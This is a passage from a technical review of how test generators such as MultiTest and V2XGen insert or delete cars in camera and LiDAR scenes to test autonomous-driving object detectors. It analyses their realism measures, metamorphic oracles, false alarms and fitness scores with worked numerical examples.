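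Gao and colleagues also recruited 16 participants from a computer science department's mailing list to judge the results. All had at least a master's degree, and seven had more than two years of experience in autonomous driving. For each of 20 seed scenes, the participants ranked the results of four methods on the naturalness of the image, the naturalness of the point cloud and the agreement between the two. The methods combined either rendered or copied cars with either MultiTest's poses or unconstrained ones.

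More participants preferred MultiTest than any other method on all three questions, and its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). That p-value may be too low, because Gao and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which assumes independent observations, but each participant supplied 20 rankings per question.

The study supports rendering over copying, but it does not show that the scenes look real. The participants did not have to distinguish generated scenes from recorded ones, and the best of four methods can still look artificial. The four did not include the combination of MetaOD and TauLiM, which had the best FID.

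### Small faults in large scenes

An inserted car is usually a small part of the scene. At 50 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers about 25 × 21 pixels, or 0.1% of a KITTI image. FID hardly changed when cars stood in implausible places, and a missing shadow or a badly blended edge on such a small car may change FID just as little. The same flaw may still affect the output of a detector that processes that part of the image.

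Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues (2025), in *R3D2*, calculated FID both for whole images and for crops around the vehicles. They worked with 3D reconstructions of scenes from Waymo's public dataset. For the unedited reconstructions, the two scores were nearly equal, at 9.17 for whole images and 8.97 for crops. When they replaced the vehicles with ones from another dataset, without matching the light or adding shadows, the scores rose to 46.42 and 79.73. The crops made the fault look much worse. (MultiTest's scores cannot be compared with these, because the images and sample sizes differ.)

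Point clouds have the same problem. Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MObI* that Fréchet distances are too coarse to reveal faults in a single object because they cover the full point cloud. They instead compare small patches of depth and intensity (the strength of the reflected laser light) around the inserted object with the original patches. This works only when they put an object back where a real one stood, since otherwise there is no original to compare with.

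*A Realism Metric for Generated LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022) uses another approach that needs no matching original. Its network separately classifies 256 small neighbourhoods in a point cloud, which could help a tester find the part that looks artificial.

Experts can also notice faults that remain after a generator's overall scores improve. In *Learning to Generate Realistic LiDAR Point Clouds*, Zyrianov and colleagues (2022) used FRD to evaluate a program that generates entire LiDAR scans. They report good results but say that experienced researchers could still recognise the scans as artificial, because distant objects lacked detail and walls were not straight enough.

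### Which LiDAR effects matter to a detector

Realism scores do not show which imperfections change a detector's output. Marcus, Vogel and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Synth It Like KITTI*. They trained a LiDAR detector, Voxel R-CNN, on real KITTI data and ran it on scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, using a different model of the LiDAR each time. The table gives the detector's 3D AP for cars at medium difficulty, with an IoU threshold of 0.7.

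| LiDAR model | AP |
|---|---|
| Beams stop at car windows | 62.67 |
| Beams pass through windows | 68.34 |
| Two optical centres, as in KITTI's LiDAR | 76.06 |
| Two optical centres and Gaussian noise | 74.21 |
| Two optical centres and dropped points | 74.04 |

Noise and dropped points, the two imperfections that MultiTest simulates, changed AP by only about 2 points. Letting the beams pass through the car windows added nearly 6 points, and modelling the sensor's two optical centres added almost 8 more. Marcus and colleagues conclude that the holes windows leave in a car's LiDAR data are a strong cue for the detector.

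MultiTest, as Gao and colleagues describe it, casts all rays from one centre and keeps the first hit, so a closed window presumably returns points like a door. This may make some of the cars that detectors miss in its scenes harder to recognise. The size of the effect is uncertain because MultiTest simulates only the inserted cars and leaves the rest of the scan as recorded. Voxel R-CNN also groups points into small cells, which smooths out much of the noise, but Marcus and colleagues warn that other networks may respond differently.

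The way points disappear may matter too. MultiTest removes them at random, but a real LiDAR is more likely to lose beams that hit dark or steeply angled surfaces. Marcus and colleagues model this through the intensity:

I = B · (N · L)ⁿ

B is the surface brightness, estimated from the camera image. N · L is the cosine of the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, and n is a random number between 0 and 8. If the beam arrives at 60 degrees from the perpendicular and n is 2, the intensity is a quarter of B. The program subtracts a small amount from every value and removes points whose value falls below zero.

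Simulated intensity can mislead a detector. When Marcus and colleagues trained detectors on simulated data and tested them on real data, including intensity values lowered AP from 64.29 to 55.53. The detectors had evidently learned a pattern absent from real data.

Marcus and colleagues also found that the size of the ground-truth boxes has a large effect on a detector's score. Human annotators often draw tight boxes around the visible points, while a simulator's boxes cover the whole car. On the same point clouds, the detector trained on KITTI scored 43.92 against CARLA's full-size boxes and 68.34 against boxes shrunk to imitate human labels. An inserted car with a geometrically perfect box can therefore produce localisation errors that stem from labelling habits. MultiTest's lower IoU threshold of 0.5 makes this less likely.

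### Objects from generative models

Gao and colleagues suggest diffusion models as a next step for MultiTest. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually removes it until an image remains. For inpainting, the program masks part of an existing image. The model then fills the gap to match the surroundings and can add suitable light and shadows.

MObI, the tool by Buburuzan and colleagues, inserts an object into camera and LiDAR data at the same time, using one reference photo of the object and a 3D box that specifies where it should go. It converts the LiDAR point cloud into a range image, a grid in which each cell contains the depth and intensity measured in one direction. The model then fills in the camera image and the range image together over 50 steps, and each half of the model uses information from the other. Finally, MObI copies the new pixels and points back into the scene.

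When the researchers replaced objects in nuScenes scenes, MObI's FID for the patches around them was 9.00, better than the 15.29 for copying and pasting. However, the model can fail when the position does not suit the scene, such as a truck on the pavement. It also turned a horse into a brown car, because it had trained only on cars and pedestrians, and it can alter background objects that overlap the masked area. These limits are serious for a search for unusual positions, because the rendering may get worse where the detector is most likely to fail.

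In *MultiEditor*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) give the diffusion model more guidance. They use 3D Gaussian splatting to represent each vehicle as a cloud of small coloured blobs, and derive a picture and a depth map from it. The model then blends these into the camera and LiDAR data. They removed shadows as well as vehicles from the training images so that the model would learn to restore both, including shadows that fall outside the masked area.

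MultiEditor scored 3.16 on a measure of depth agreement between image and point cloud, where lower is better, while a combination of separate image and LiDAR editors scored 11.34. Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to the module that exchanges information between the two halves of their model, but the score without it was 3.20. More of the gain probably comes from using the same 3D model of the vehicle for both the image and the point cloud, which is also the principle behind MultiTest.

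R3D2, a tool by Ljungbergh and colleagues, places the vehicle with ordinary 3D rendering, then uses a diffusion model to add shadows, reflections and matching light in a single step. To train the model, they replaced real vehicles in reconstructed scenes with artificial copies and taught it to recover the original photograph. For vehicles from another dataset, the diffusion model reduced the FID of the image crops from 79.73 to 16.48. R3D2 processes about 13 images per second, fast enough for a search that needs many candidates. But it works only on camera images and treats each one separately, so a vehicle may flicker in a video.

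The 3D models are also improving. ShapeNet's cars are artificial designs that a tester has to scale to a realistic size. *Unposed-to-3D* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) reconstructs cars from ordinary driving images and predicts their real dimensions, so a tester can insert them without manual scaling or rotation. Its shape error on a dataset of real cars was 0.58, compared with 1.31 for the best competing method. A second module adapts the car's colours to the new scene.

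Generative methods can make the labels inaccurate. A renderer draws the car exactly where its 3D box is, but a diffusion model may not. R3D2 sometimes shifts or reshapes a vehicle because its training pairs were slightly misaligned. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) inserts objects into six camera views and adjusts the boxes afterwards. A vision-language model finds the object in the edited image, and the program fits the 3D box to that detection. The label then depends on how well that model detects the object, so its errors can look like failures of the detector under test.

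*Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (2026) uses detectors to identify the objects its image generator has added. This is reasonable for producing training data, but in a test generator, checking insertions with a detector could remove useful tests, as V2XGen's check may do.

Much of this work is aimed at training rather than testing. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025) replaced the vehicles in 8,000 Waymo images and added the edited images to the training data of a camera-based detector. The detector's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose from 0.053 to 0.064. This suggests that the edited vehicles resemble real ones in ways that matter for detection, though adding the images also doubled the training data.

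### Detectors tested on generated scenes

Buburuzan and colleagues ran BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data, without retraining it, on scenes in which MObI had redrawn 372 existing objects. Its mAP for cars fell only slightly, from 0.885 to 0.878, but most objects in these scenes were still the originals. For the redrawn cars it detected, the average position error rose from 0.145 to 0.299 metres and the average heading error from about 1 degree to 9 degrees.

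There was no search for difficult cases here, so these figures are a rough estimate of the error that the rendering itself introduces. For a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, a position error of 0.3 metres reduces the IoU to 0.86 if forwards and to 0.74 if sideways. An average error of this size would not count as a failure at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but it would raise a fitness score that includes the IoU.

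In *AUTHENTICATION*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) reverse the procedure by keeping the vehicle and generating new surroundings, such as snow, fog or glare. They guide the diffusion model with the detector's gradients, which indicate how to change the image to make detection worse. This requires access to the detector's internals, so it is not black-box testing. The detector failed on 6.58% of the generated images, with errors including missed vehicles and a falsely detected aeroplane.

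Zarei and colleagues give weak evidence that the failures are not due to unrealistic images. They found that images that caused failures were about as similar to the original photo as those that didn't, but they compared 76 images, and if the failure rate refers to these, only five caused failures. Similarity to the original is also a poor measure of realism when the aim is to change the season or the weather.

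*Agent-OBJ* (2026) is closer to guided insertion. A language model repeatedly revises the description of a pedestrian-like 3D object, and the program renders each version into matching camera and LiDAR data. It then runs a camera detector and a fusion detector on the data from several viewpoints, using only their outputs. With ten viewpoints, each version requires 20 detector runs. The study looks for objects that attackers could use to evade detection, so the failures it finds depend on a deliberately designed appearance, whereas MultiTest's cars come from a fixed library.

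## Deciding whether the detector has failed

A generated scene has no human labels, so the tester needs another way to decide whether the detector's boxes are right. Software testers call this the oracle problem, which arises when a program's output is difficult or impractical to check. TrashFuzz runs a whole driving system and checks whether the vehicle obeys traffic laws, but tools that run only a detector have to check its boxes.

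Metamorphic testing detects failures by comparing the outputs of several runs. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a recognition program that should find the same objects in a video whether it plays forwards or backwards. If a bicycle appears in only one output, the tester knows, without watching the video, that the program has made a mistake. But the comparison does not show which output is wrong.

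### Two relations for an inserted object

MetaOD runs the detector d on the original photograph i and on i′, the same photograph with an object pasted in. It removes the new object's detection from the second output and requires that

d(i) ≈ d(i′) \ {detected box of the new object}

Adding an object that covers no others should leave the other detections unchanged. Wang and Su ignore the new object itself because a badly blended cut-out can be hard to recognise, and they did not want to count that as a detector failure.

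MultiTest also requires the detector to find the new car:

d(m) ∪ {true box of the new car} ≈ d(m′)

Here m is the image and point cloud of the seed scene, and m′ is the version with the car inserted. A detector that misses the inserted car but leaves its other detections unchanged passes MetaOD's check and fails MultiTest's.

The sign ≈ means agreement measured by AP, with the left side as the ground truth. Neither tool requires exact equality, because boxes often shift slightly between runs. Wang and Su require an mAP of 100%, but this still allows some differences. A box only needs enough overlap with its counterpart, for example an IoU above 0.5. AP also ranks boxes by confidence, so a false detection doesn't lower AP if it ranks below every correct one. Suppose the detector finds the same three cars as before, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and adds a false one at 0.6. AP stays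 at 100%, and would fall only if the false car ranked above a correct one, say at 0.75.

Gao and colleagues do not state how far AP may fall before a scene violates their relation. AP changes in large steps when it is computed on a single scene. If the detector should find three cars and finds two, with no false detections, it reaches 26 of KITTI's 40 recall levels and AP drops from 100% to 65%. The tolerance for small shifts in the detected boxes therefore comes almost entirely from the IoU threshold.

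### The detector's earlier mistakes

Both relations treat the detector's output on the seed scene as correct. MultiTest's algorithm departs from its formula by loading the dataset's labels and adding the new car's box to them. There are therefore three possible comparisons.

Suppose a seed scene contains cars A, B and C, and the detector finds A and B but misses C. The tester inserts car N, which hides nothing. The table shows the errors that each comparison reports for four possible outputs.

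| Detected after insertion | MetaOD's relation | MultiTest's formula | Labels plus the new car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, N | None | None | C missed |
| A, B | None | N missed | C and N missed |
| A, N | B missed | B missed | B and C missed |
| A, B, C, N | C is a false detection | C is a false detection | None |

In the last row the detector has corrected its mistake, but both relations count this as an error if C's confidence is high enough to lower AP. In the first row they count no error, although the detector still misses C. A detector that never finds distant cars would therefore satisfy MetaOD's relation.

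MetaOD's comparison works on any photograph, labelled or not. Checking the output against labels correctly shows whether the detector is wrong, but it also counts C as a failure of the generated test, even though the detector would have missed C anyway.

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, deal with old mistakes by subtraction. They change a street photograph and its human-made label together, score the program's output on both versions and calculate

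drop = score before − score after

Woodlief and colleagues tested programs that assign a class to every pixel, and scored them by the percentage of pixels they got right. If a program scores 85% on the original image and 78% on the changed one, the drop is 7 points, and subtracting cancels most of the errors it was already making. They also removed 42 of 3,475 photographs because even the best program scored below 95% on them.

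LiDAR testing adopted both ideas. In 2022, LiRTest altered point clouds and used metamorphic relations to find failures in 3D detectors. The AP-based comparison in MultiTest and V2XGen comes partly from LiRTest. Guo and colleagues describe 2023 work by Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum, who changed the contents of scenes in recorded LiDAR scans to test programs that classify each point. When every point has a label, inserting a car changes the expected answer for a known set of points, so the tester does not have to match boxes.

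### Shifted boxes

Comparing two detections with each other can give a different verdict from comparing each with the truth. Suppose a car's true box in the image is 100 pixels wide, and the detector always gets the box's size and vertical position right.

- Before the insertion the detector places the box 18 pixels too far left, and afterwards 18 pixels too far right. Each box has an IoU of 82 / 118 = 0.69 with the truth, so both are correct. Their IoU with each other is 64 / 136 = 0.47, so MetaOD reports an error.
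- Before the insertion the box is 25 pixels too far left, and afterwards 50 pixels. The second box has an IoU of only 50 / 150 = 0.33 with the truth, so it is a localisation error. But the two boxes have an IoU of 75 / 125 = 0.6 with each other, and MetaOD reports nothing.

This may be rare in practice, since Wang and Su found no localisation errors among the images they checked by hand.

### Objects hidden by the new car

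A detector should not fail a test for missing a car that is too hidden to see. MetaOD avoids this problem by never letting the inserted object overlap an existing one. MultiTest allows overlap, because cars in traffic often hide each other, but does not count objects that are more than 90% hidden.

A fixed percentage does not account for distance. With the LiDAR from the earlier example, a car 89% hidden keeps about 120 points at 10 metres but only about 5 at 50 metres. MultiTest counts either car as missed if the detector does not report it, though few people would recognise a car from five points. A minimum number of visible points or pixels would be a more consistent standard.

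The rule also covers only objects that were in the scene before the latest insertion. Gao and colleagues set no such limit for the new car, so it may stand behind a van. V2XGen's placement rules do set one.

MultiTest's error categories also have a gap for partly hidden cars. Suppose a new car's box in the image covers the left 60 pixels of an older car's box, and both boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally high. The older car is 60% hidden, so it still counts. The detector reports the new car correctly but misses the older one.

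Under Gao and colleagues' formula, an object is missed only if no reported box overlaps it at all. The new car's box overlaps the undetected car with an IoU of 60 / 140 = 0.43, so the undetected car does not count as missed. The failure does not count as a localisation error either, because that formula excludes boxes that correctly match another car, but it does lower AP.

This happens only in images, because the 3D boxes of separate cars rarely overlap. Gao and colleagues similarly found very few false detections in images, and suggest this is because a reported box there nearly always touches a real one. In V2XGen, Guo and colleagues use a simpler rule that avoids this problem, counting an object as missed if no reported box has an IoU above 0.5 with it.

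### The confidence cut-off

Gao and colleagues count only errors where the detector's confidence is above 0.5, to leave out trivial faults. This makes sense for false detections and badly placed boxes, because most driving software would ignore a box with a confidence of 0.1.

A missed object has no box, so it has no confidence score. The program probably discards all boxes with confidence scores of 0.5 or less and then looks for objects without a box. If so, the cut-off adds missed objects instead of removing trivial ones.

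Suppose a scene has five cars. The detector reports them with confidences of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3, and it also reports a car that isn't there, with confidence 0.55.

| Cut-off | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0 |

The number of missed objects depends on the confidence cut-off as much as on the detector. This matters most when comparing detectors, because one may give 0.4 to cars that another gives 0.6, and a cut-off between those scores would count the cars as missed by only the first. If both detectors rank the boxes in the same order, their AP would still be the same, since AP depends on the ranking. Comparing guided with random generation on the same detector is safer because the cut-off affects both, but a guided search could still collect many cars whose confidence has dropped from just above the cut-off to just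 below it.

### Removing an object

V2XGen can also delete a car. The corresponding relation is

d(s) \ {true box of the deleted car} ≈ d(s′)

where s is the original scene, with point clouds from all the vehicles, and s′ is the scene without the car. The detector should report what it reported before, minus the deleted car. This fits a general pattern that *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* lists, in which the second output should be a subset of the first.

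Deleting a car is harder to simulate than inserting one because the program has to show what was behind the car. V2XGen removes all points inside the car's labelled box and casts new rays onto a reconstructed road surface. If the car was hiding part of another labelled object, V2XGen replaces that object with a 3D model of the same size and renders the newly visible part.

The relation can then raise a false alarm. Suppose the deleted car hid most of a second car, so the detector missed the second one. After the deletion, the detector finds the second car, and the relation counts it as a false detection. Checking against labels avoids this error, and V2XGen's algorithm keeps an updated set, but labels don't help if the second car was so well hidden that the annotators never labelled it. V2XGen would not restore an unlabelled car, so a correct detector would pass on a scene that shows empty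 road where a car really stood.

The missing background is a bigger obstacle in photographs. Wang and Su considered deleting objects but postponed it because deletion leaves a blank patch. Woodlief and colleagues tried filling such patches with a neural network, but this left distortions where a car had been, and the new pixels had no known label.

### V2XGen's detectability filter

V2XGen keeps a scene only if at least one vehicle's detector, working alone, finds the inserted or moved car. If the cooperative system misses that car, it has lost a detection that one vehicle made by itself. That failure is more serious than missing a car that no vehicle detected, and it is harder to attribute to the rendering.

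The filter discards more well-rendered cars when the detectors share weaknesses. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of well-rendered cars. If their misses are independent, both miss the same car 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both were trained on the same data and tend to miss the same unusual car shapes, the figure could approach 20%, and the discarded scenes would be the ones that show the shared weakness most clearly.

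The filter doesn't guarantee realism either, because a detector may recognise a car that looks artificial. It also can't check a deletion, which leaves no object to detect. Having a person review the rejected scenes would still guard against unrealistic ones without losing real detector failures.

### How many alarms are false

Woodlief and colleagues provide the most useful count of false positives, which they define as failures on scenes that could not occur in the real world. They generated 150,000 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of labelled street photographs, by adding cars, adding people and recolouring cars. They pasted each new object at the pixel position it had in its source photograph and checked its brightness, but added no shadow.

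Across five programs, 884 of these images caused 1,210 drops of at least 1 point. The three researchers inspected every image with a drop of 5 points or more and a tenth of the rest. If any of them thought an image could not be real, they counted it as a false alarm.

| Program | Drop of 1 to 5 points | 5 to 10 points | 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
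| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | No cases |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | No cases |

For four of the five programs, false alarms were more common among the larger drops. Some of these percentages are based on very few images, since there were only 20 drops of 10 points or more in total. Still, the pattern is a problem for a search that looks for the largest failures. Typical faults in the images were a car pasted over a pedestrian, wrong perspective and inconsistent lighting.

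Woodlief and colleagues consider the rates tolerable because a person needs only a few seconds to reject an image. They also tried to automate the check by training a network on more than 48,000 real and generated images. The network learned to distinguish real images from generated ones, but not plausible generated images from implausible ones.

MultiTest's placement rules and rendering should prevent some of these faults, but Gao and colleagues give no comparable count. They also do not separate missed inserted cars from missed original ones. This matters because a rendering fault is most likely to affect the inserted car, which Wang and Su chose to ignore.

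For each of six cooperative detectors, Guo and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between AP and FRD, which measures how far generated point clouds are from real ones. All six correlations were negative. They conclude that there is no evidence that unrealistic changes lowered the detectors' performance.

The result seems to suggest the opposite. A negative correlation means that the detectors did worse on less realistic scenes, as they would if rendering faults caused some of the failures. The correlation doesn't prove this, because scenes with more changes may be both less realistic and harder for reasons unrelated to rendering. On V2V4Real, the average FRD rose from 187 after one change to 232 after three.

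Repeating a test removes false alarms caused by random variation in the simulation. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes a tool that reruns each alarm in a driving simulator and takes the median result. Of 412 alarms, 53 (12.9%) then fell below the threshold.

Repeating a test does not help when the scene or the relation is at fault, because the same false alarm recurs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports this for programs that process text, where 21% of true alarms and 23% of false alarms recurred in all ten runs. In the question-answering task, 31% of the false alarms came from the measure of similarity between two answers, which has the same role as IoU for boxes.

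A tester can check a relation directly by comparing its verdicts with those from labels. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) sets out such a comparison for programs that locate keypoints, such as a person's joints. It applies the same error measure and threshold to both kinds of test and compares how many failures each finds. Testers could do the same with insertion tools wherever the seed scenes have labels. For MetaOD, this would show how often the tool reports an error because the detector corrected an earlier mistake, as with car C.

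## Scoring a scene from the detector's output

A search has to rank scenes using the detector's list of boxes, even when the oracle gives those scenes the same verdict. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) notes that object detectors can produce thousands of detections per image, while its optimisation method needs a single number. MultiTest and V2XGen both reduce the boxes to a single number, but the same missed car can score high in one tool and close to zero in the other.

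### MultiTest's score

Gao and colleagues use one term for each of their three kinds of failure. The term for missed objects is

F_miss = Σ (1 − d / d_max)

The sum runs over all missed objects, d is an object's distance from the LiDAR, and d_max is the LiDAR's maximum range. An object at or beyond that range adds nothing. The term for false detections has the same form, but multiplies each part by the detector's confidence c:

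F_false = Σ c · (1 − d / d_max)

The term for localisation errors looks only at the worst of the remaining boxes:

F_loc = max (1 − IoU)

The fitness is a weighted sum:

fitness = 0.5 · F_miss + 0.25 · F_false + 0.25 · F_loc

Gao and colleagues weight nearby objects more heavily because missing a nearby car can cause a collision, and a confident false detection nearby can make the vehicle brake hard unnecessarily.

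Suppose the LiDAR has a range of 100 metres. The detector misses a car 20 metres away and reports a nonexistent car at 50 metres with confidence 0.6. It detects all the other cars, and the lowest IoU among them is 0.55. The table also shows the score if the missed car is 95 metres away instead.

| Distance of the missed car | F_miss | F_false | F_loc | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5875 |
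| 95 m | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.2125 |

At 95 metres, the missed car contributes only 0.025 to the fitness. The box with an IoU of 0.55 contributes 0.1125, more than four times as much, although it counts as a correct detection.

Because F_loc ignores distance, the score can fall when the detector gets worse. Suppose the detector's box for a car 80 metres away has an IoU of 0.3, and every other box is perfect. The fitness is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. If inserting another car then makes the detector miss the distant car, the fitness drops to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and MultiTest discards the new scene because its score is lower. Multiplying 1 − IoU by the same distance factor would fix this, since the badly placed box would then contribute only 0.035.

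The distance is also measured in a straight line from the LiDAR, so a car parked at the kerb counts as much as one stopped in the vehicle's lane if both are 20 metres away.

As published, the formula for F_loc compares every true box with every reported box. Boxes around different cars usually have an IoU of 0, so the term would be 1 in almost any scene with two detected cars. The program presumably pairs each car with its own detection first.

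### V2XGen's score

V2XGen tests whether other vehicles help the main vehicle to detect objects it cannot see well. Guo and colleagues therefore score missed objects that are hidden from the main vehicle or far from it, but easy for the helping vehicles to see:

F_hidden = Σ h₀ · (1 − h₁) · … · (1 − hₙ)

F_far = Σ r₀ · (1 − r₁) · … · (1 − rₙ)

Both sums run over the missed objects. For each object, h₀ is the share hidden from the main vehicle, and h₁ to hₙ are the shares hidden from the n helping vehicles. The values r₀ to rₙ are the object's distances from the same vehicles, each divided by that vehicle's LiDAR range and capped at 1. The fitness is 0.5 · F_hidden + 0.5 · F_far.

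Suppose the system misses a car that is 80% hidden from the main vehicle and 10% hidden from a single helper. The car is 80 metres from the main vehicle and 20 metres from the helper, and both LiDARs have a range of 100 metres. Then F_hidden is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, F_far is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the fitness is 0.68.

The next table shows how much missing this car adds to the fitness, compared with missing a car that is in full view and 20 metres from both vehicles.

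| Missed car | MultiTest | V2XGen |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m away, mostly hidden | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 20 m away, in full view | 0.40 | 0.08 |

MultiTest gives higher scores to misses that are more likely to cause a collision, and V2XGen to misses that cooperation should have prevented. Neither ranking is wrong, but a tester who reuses either formula also adopts its priorities. For example, V2XGen's fitness function has no term for false detections, so a system that reports ten cars on an empty road gets a fitness score of zero. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation concentrates on hidden and distant objects, and suggest changing the fitness function to cover near and visible ones.

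Because V2XGen's formula multiplies values across helpers, adding a helper can lower the score. Suppose a second helper joins the example, 60 metres from the missed car, with half of the car hidden from it. F_hidden falls to 0.36, F_far falls to 0.256, and the fitness drops from 0.68 to 0.308. Missing the car despite the extra information seems a worse failure, but the score is less than half as high. V2XGen's placement rules require only one helper to have a view of the car, so the generator permits scenes in which another helper cannot see it at all. F_hidden is then zero, however good the first helper's view is. Using only the best-placed helper's value would avoid both problems.

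### What the weights change

Guo and colleagues tested how much the weights matter by setting one to 1 and the other to 0. They counted a missed object as an occlusion error if it was at least partly hidden from the main vehicle and as a long-range error if it was more than 50 metres away, so one missed object could count as both.

For the early-fusion system, which combines the vehicles' raw point clouds, occlusion-only weights yielded 1,833 occlusion errors and 464 long-range errors on the V2V4Real dataset. Long-range-only weights yielded 1,420 occlusion errors and 1,056 long-range errors. The table gives averages over all six systems and includes results for the equal weights used in the main experiment.

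| Weights | V2V4Real, occlusion errors | V2V4Real, long-range errors | V2X-Real, occlusion errors | V2X-Real, long-range errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion only | 1,854 | 493 | 800 | 859 |
| Equal | 1,790 | 927 | 738 | 1,252 |
| Long range only | 1,339 | 1,262 | 519 | 1,395 |

All six systems showed the same trade-off on both datasets. Equal weights look like a good compromise. On V2V4Real they found 97% as many occlusion errors as the occlusion-only weights and 73% as many long-range errors as the long-range-only weights. On V2X-Real the figures were 92% and 90%. (This assumes that the weight experiment kept as many scenes as the main one, which Guo and colleagues do not state.)

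Even the long-range-only weights found many occlusion errors, probably because distant cars are often partly hidden and any amount of hiding is enough for an occlusion error.

The experiment shows that the weights steer the selection. This is almost guaranteed, because V2XGen generates many scenes and keeps those with the highest scores, and the score is a weighted count of the same errors that Guo and colleagues report. A harder test would be whether a particular choice of weights exposes failures that another method or a human reviewer rates as serious.

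Gao and colleagues did not run such an experiment for MultiTest. They suggest future work on changing its weights so that a developer could search mainly for one kind of failure.

A term's weight also doesn't directly show how much the term matters. In MultiTest, F_loc can never exceed 1, so it adds at most 0.25 to the fitness, but F_miss has no such limit. Three cars missed at 20 metres give an F_miss of 2.4, which adds 1.2 to the fitness. This is nearly five times the most F_loc can add, although the weight on F_miss is only twice as large.

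### Flat regions

F_miss is all or nothing for each car. Suppose the search moves an inserted car to a series of places about 20 metres away, and the detector's confidence in it falls step by step. With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, F_miss does not change until the confidence falls below 0.5. The right-hand column shows a graded alternative that multiplies the distance factor by 1 − c, where c is the confidence of the car's box, or 0 if there is no box.

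| Detector's confidence in the car | Contribution of F_miss | Graded alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| No box | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 brings the detector close to a failure, but F_miss is no higher for the new place. MultiTest keeps a scene only if its score rises, so if nothing else changes, it discards the scene with 0.55 and goes back to the easier one.

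This problem also occurs when testing ordinary software. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) examined the scores that guide a search towards particular branches of a program. For most branches, the scores had flat areas, where changing the test doesn't change the score. True-or-false conditions in the code were one cause. The search did worse when it needed many steps to reach a different score, and better when the score could take many values.

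MultiTest's score can still change between failures, because F_loc varies continuously, but this can misdirect the search. If the worst IoU in a scene falls from 0.80 to 0.79, the fitness rises by 0.0025 and MultiTest keeps the scene. It would reject a scene in which a car's confidence fell to 0.55 while its box stayed in place. F_loc also records only the worst box, so if the worst IoU is 0.6, another car's IoU can fall from 0.9 to 0.65 without changing the score.

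V2XGen's score has no equivalent of F_loc. An object contributes only if the system fails to detect it, so a scene with no missed objects scores zero.

Metamorphic relations can also provide a graded score. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tests whole driving systems and measures how far the vehicle's behaviour is from violating a relation. Suppose the relation requires the vehicle to drive at least 20% slower in fog. If it drives at 10 metres per second in clear weather, it may drive at up to 8 in fog. The score is the speed in fog minus this limit, so a speed of 9 gives 1, which is a violation. Speeds of 7 and 7.9 give −1 and −0.1. Both pass, but the search can favour the test with a speed of 7.9 because it is closer to a violation.

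An equivalent for a detector could use the margin by which each box passes the thresholds for a correct detection. If confidence and IoU must both exceed 0.5, a box with a confidence of 0.55 and an IoU of 0.8 has margins of 0.05 and 0.3. The smaller margin shows how close the detector is to missing the car.

### Scores that grow with the number of cars

A sum over objects can rise simply because a scene contains more of them. Suppose the detector misses one car at 20 metres in a scene with two cars, and three cars at 60 metres in a scene with twelve. F_miss adds 0.4 to the first scene's fitness and 0.5 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.6 to the second's, although the detector missed half of the cars in the first scene and a quarter in the second.

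This matters more for V2XGen than for MultiTest. MultiTest compares each scene only with earlier versions of the same seed scene, but V2XGen ranks scenes from all seeds in one list, which gives crowded streets an advantage.

MultiTest's score can rise just because more cars are inserted, even if their positions are no better than random. If a detector misses 10% of the cars at 20 metres wherever they stand, each car inserted at that distance raises the expected fitness by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A fair comparison with random generation therefore requires both methods to insert the same number of cars.

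The score can also fall when a new car hides one that the detector had missed. Suppose the detector missed a car 30 metres away in the seed scene, which adds 0.35 to the fitness. If the new car hides more than 90% of it, the missed car no longer counts and the fitness drops by 0.35. MultiTest will probably reject this placement unless it causes another failure that adds about as much.

Scoring by proportion keeps crowded scenes from scoring higher just because they contain more objects. *UAMTERS* (2026), a method for judging robot test suites, compares a detector with copies altered to add uncertainty. One of its scores is the share of objects that the original detects and the copies miss. Yousefizadeh and colleagues similarly average the extent of a violation over the relevant part of a drive, so a longer drive doesn't automatically score higher.

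But a plain share counts a car missed at 95 metres the same as one missed at 20. Dividing F_miss by its value if every car were missed would still give near objects more weight. With cars at 20, 50 and 70 metres, that value is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6, so missing only the nearest car gives a score of 0.5. However, every easy car would lower the score. Inserting a fourth car at 20 metres that the detector finds would reduce it to 0.33, even though the detector still misses the original car.

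### A graded score for in-car scenes

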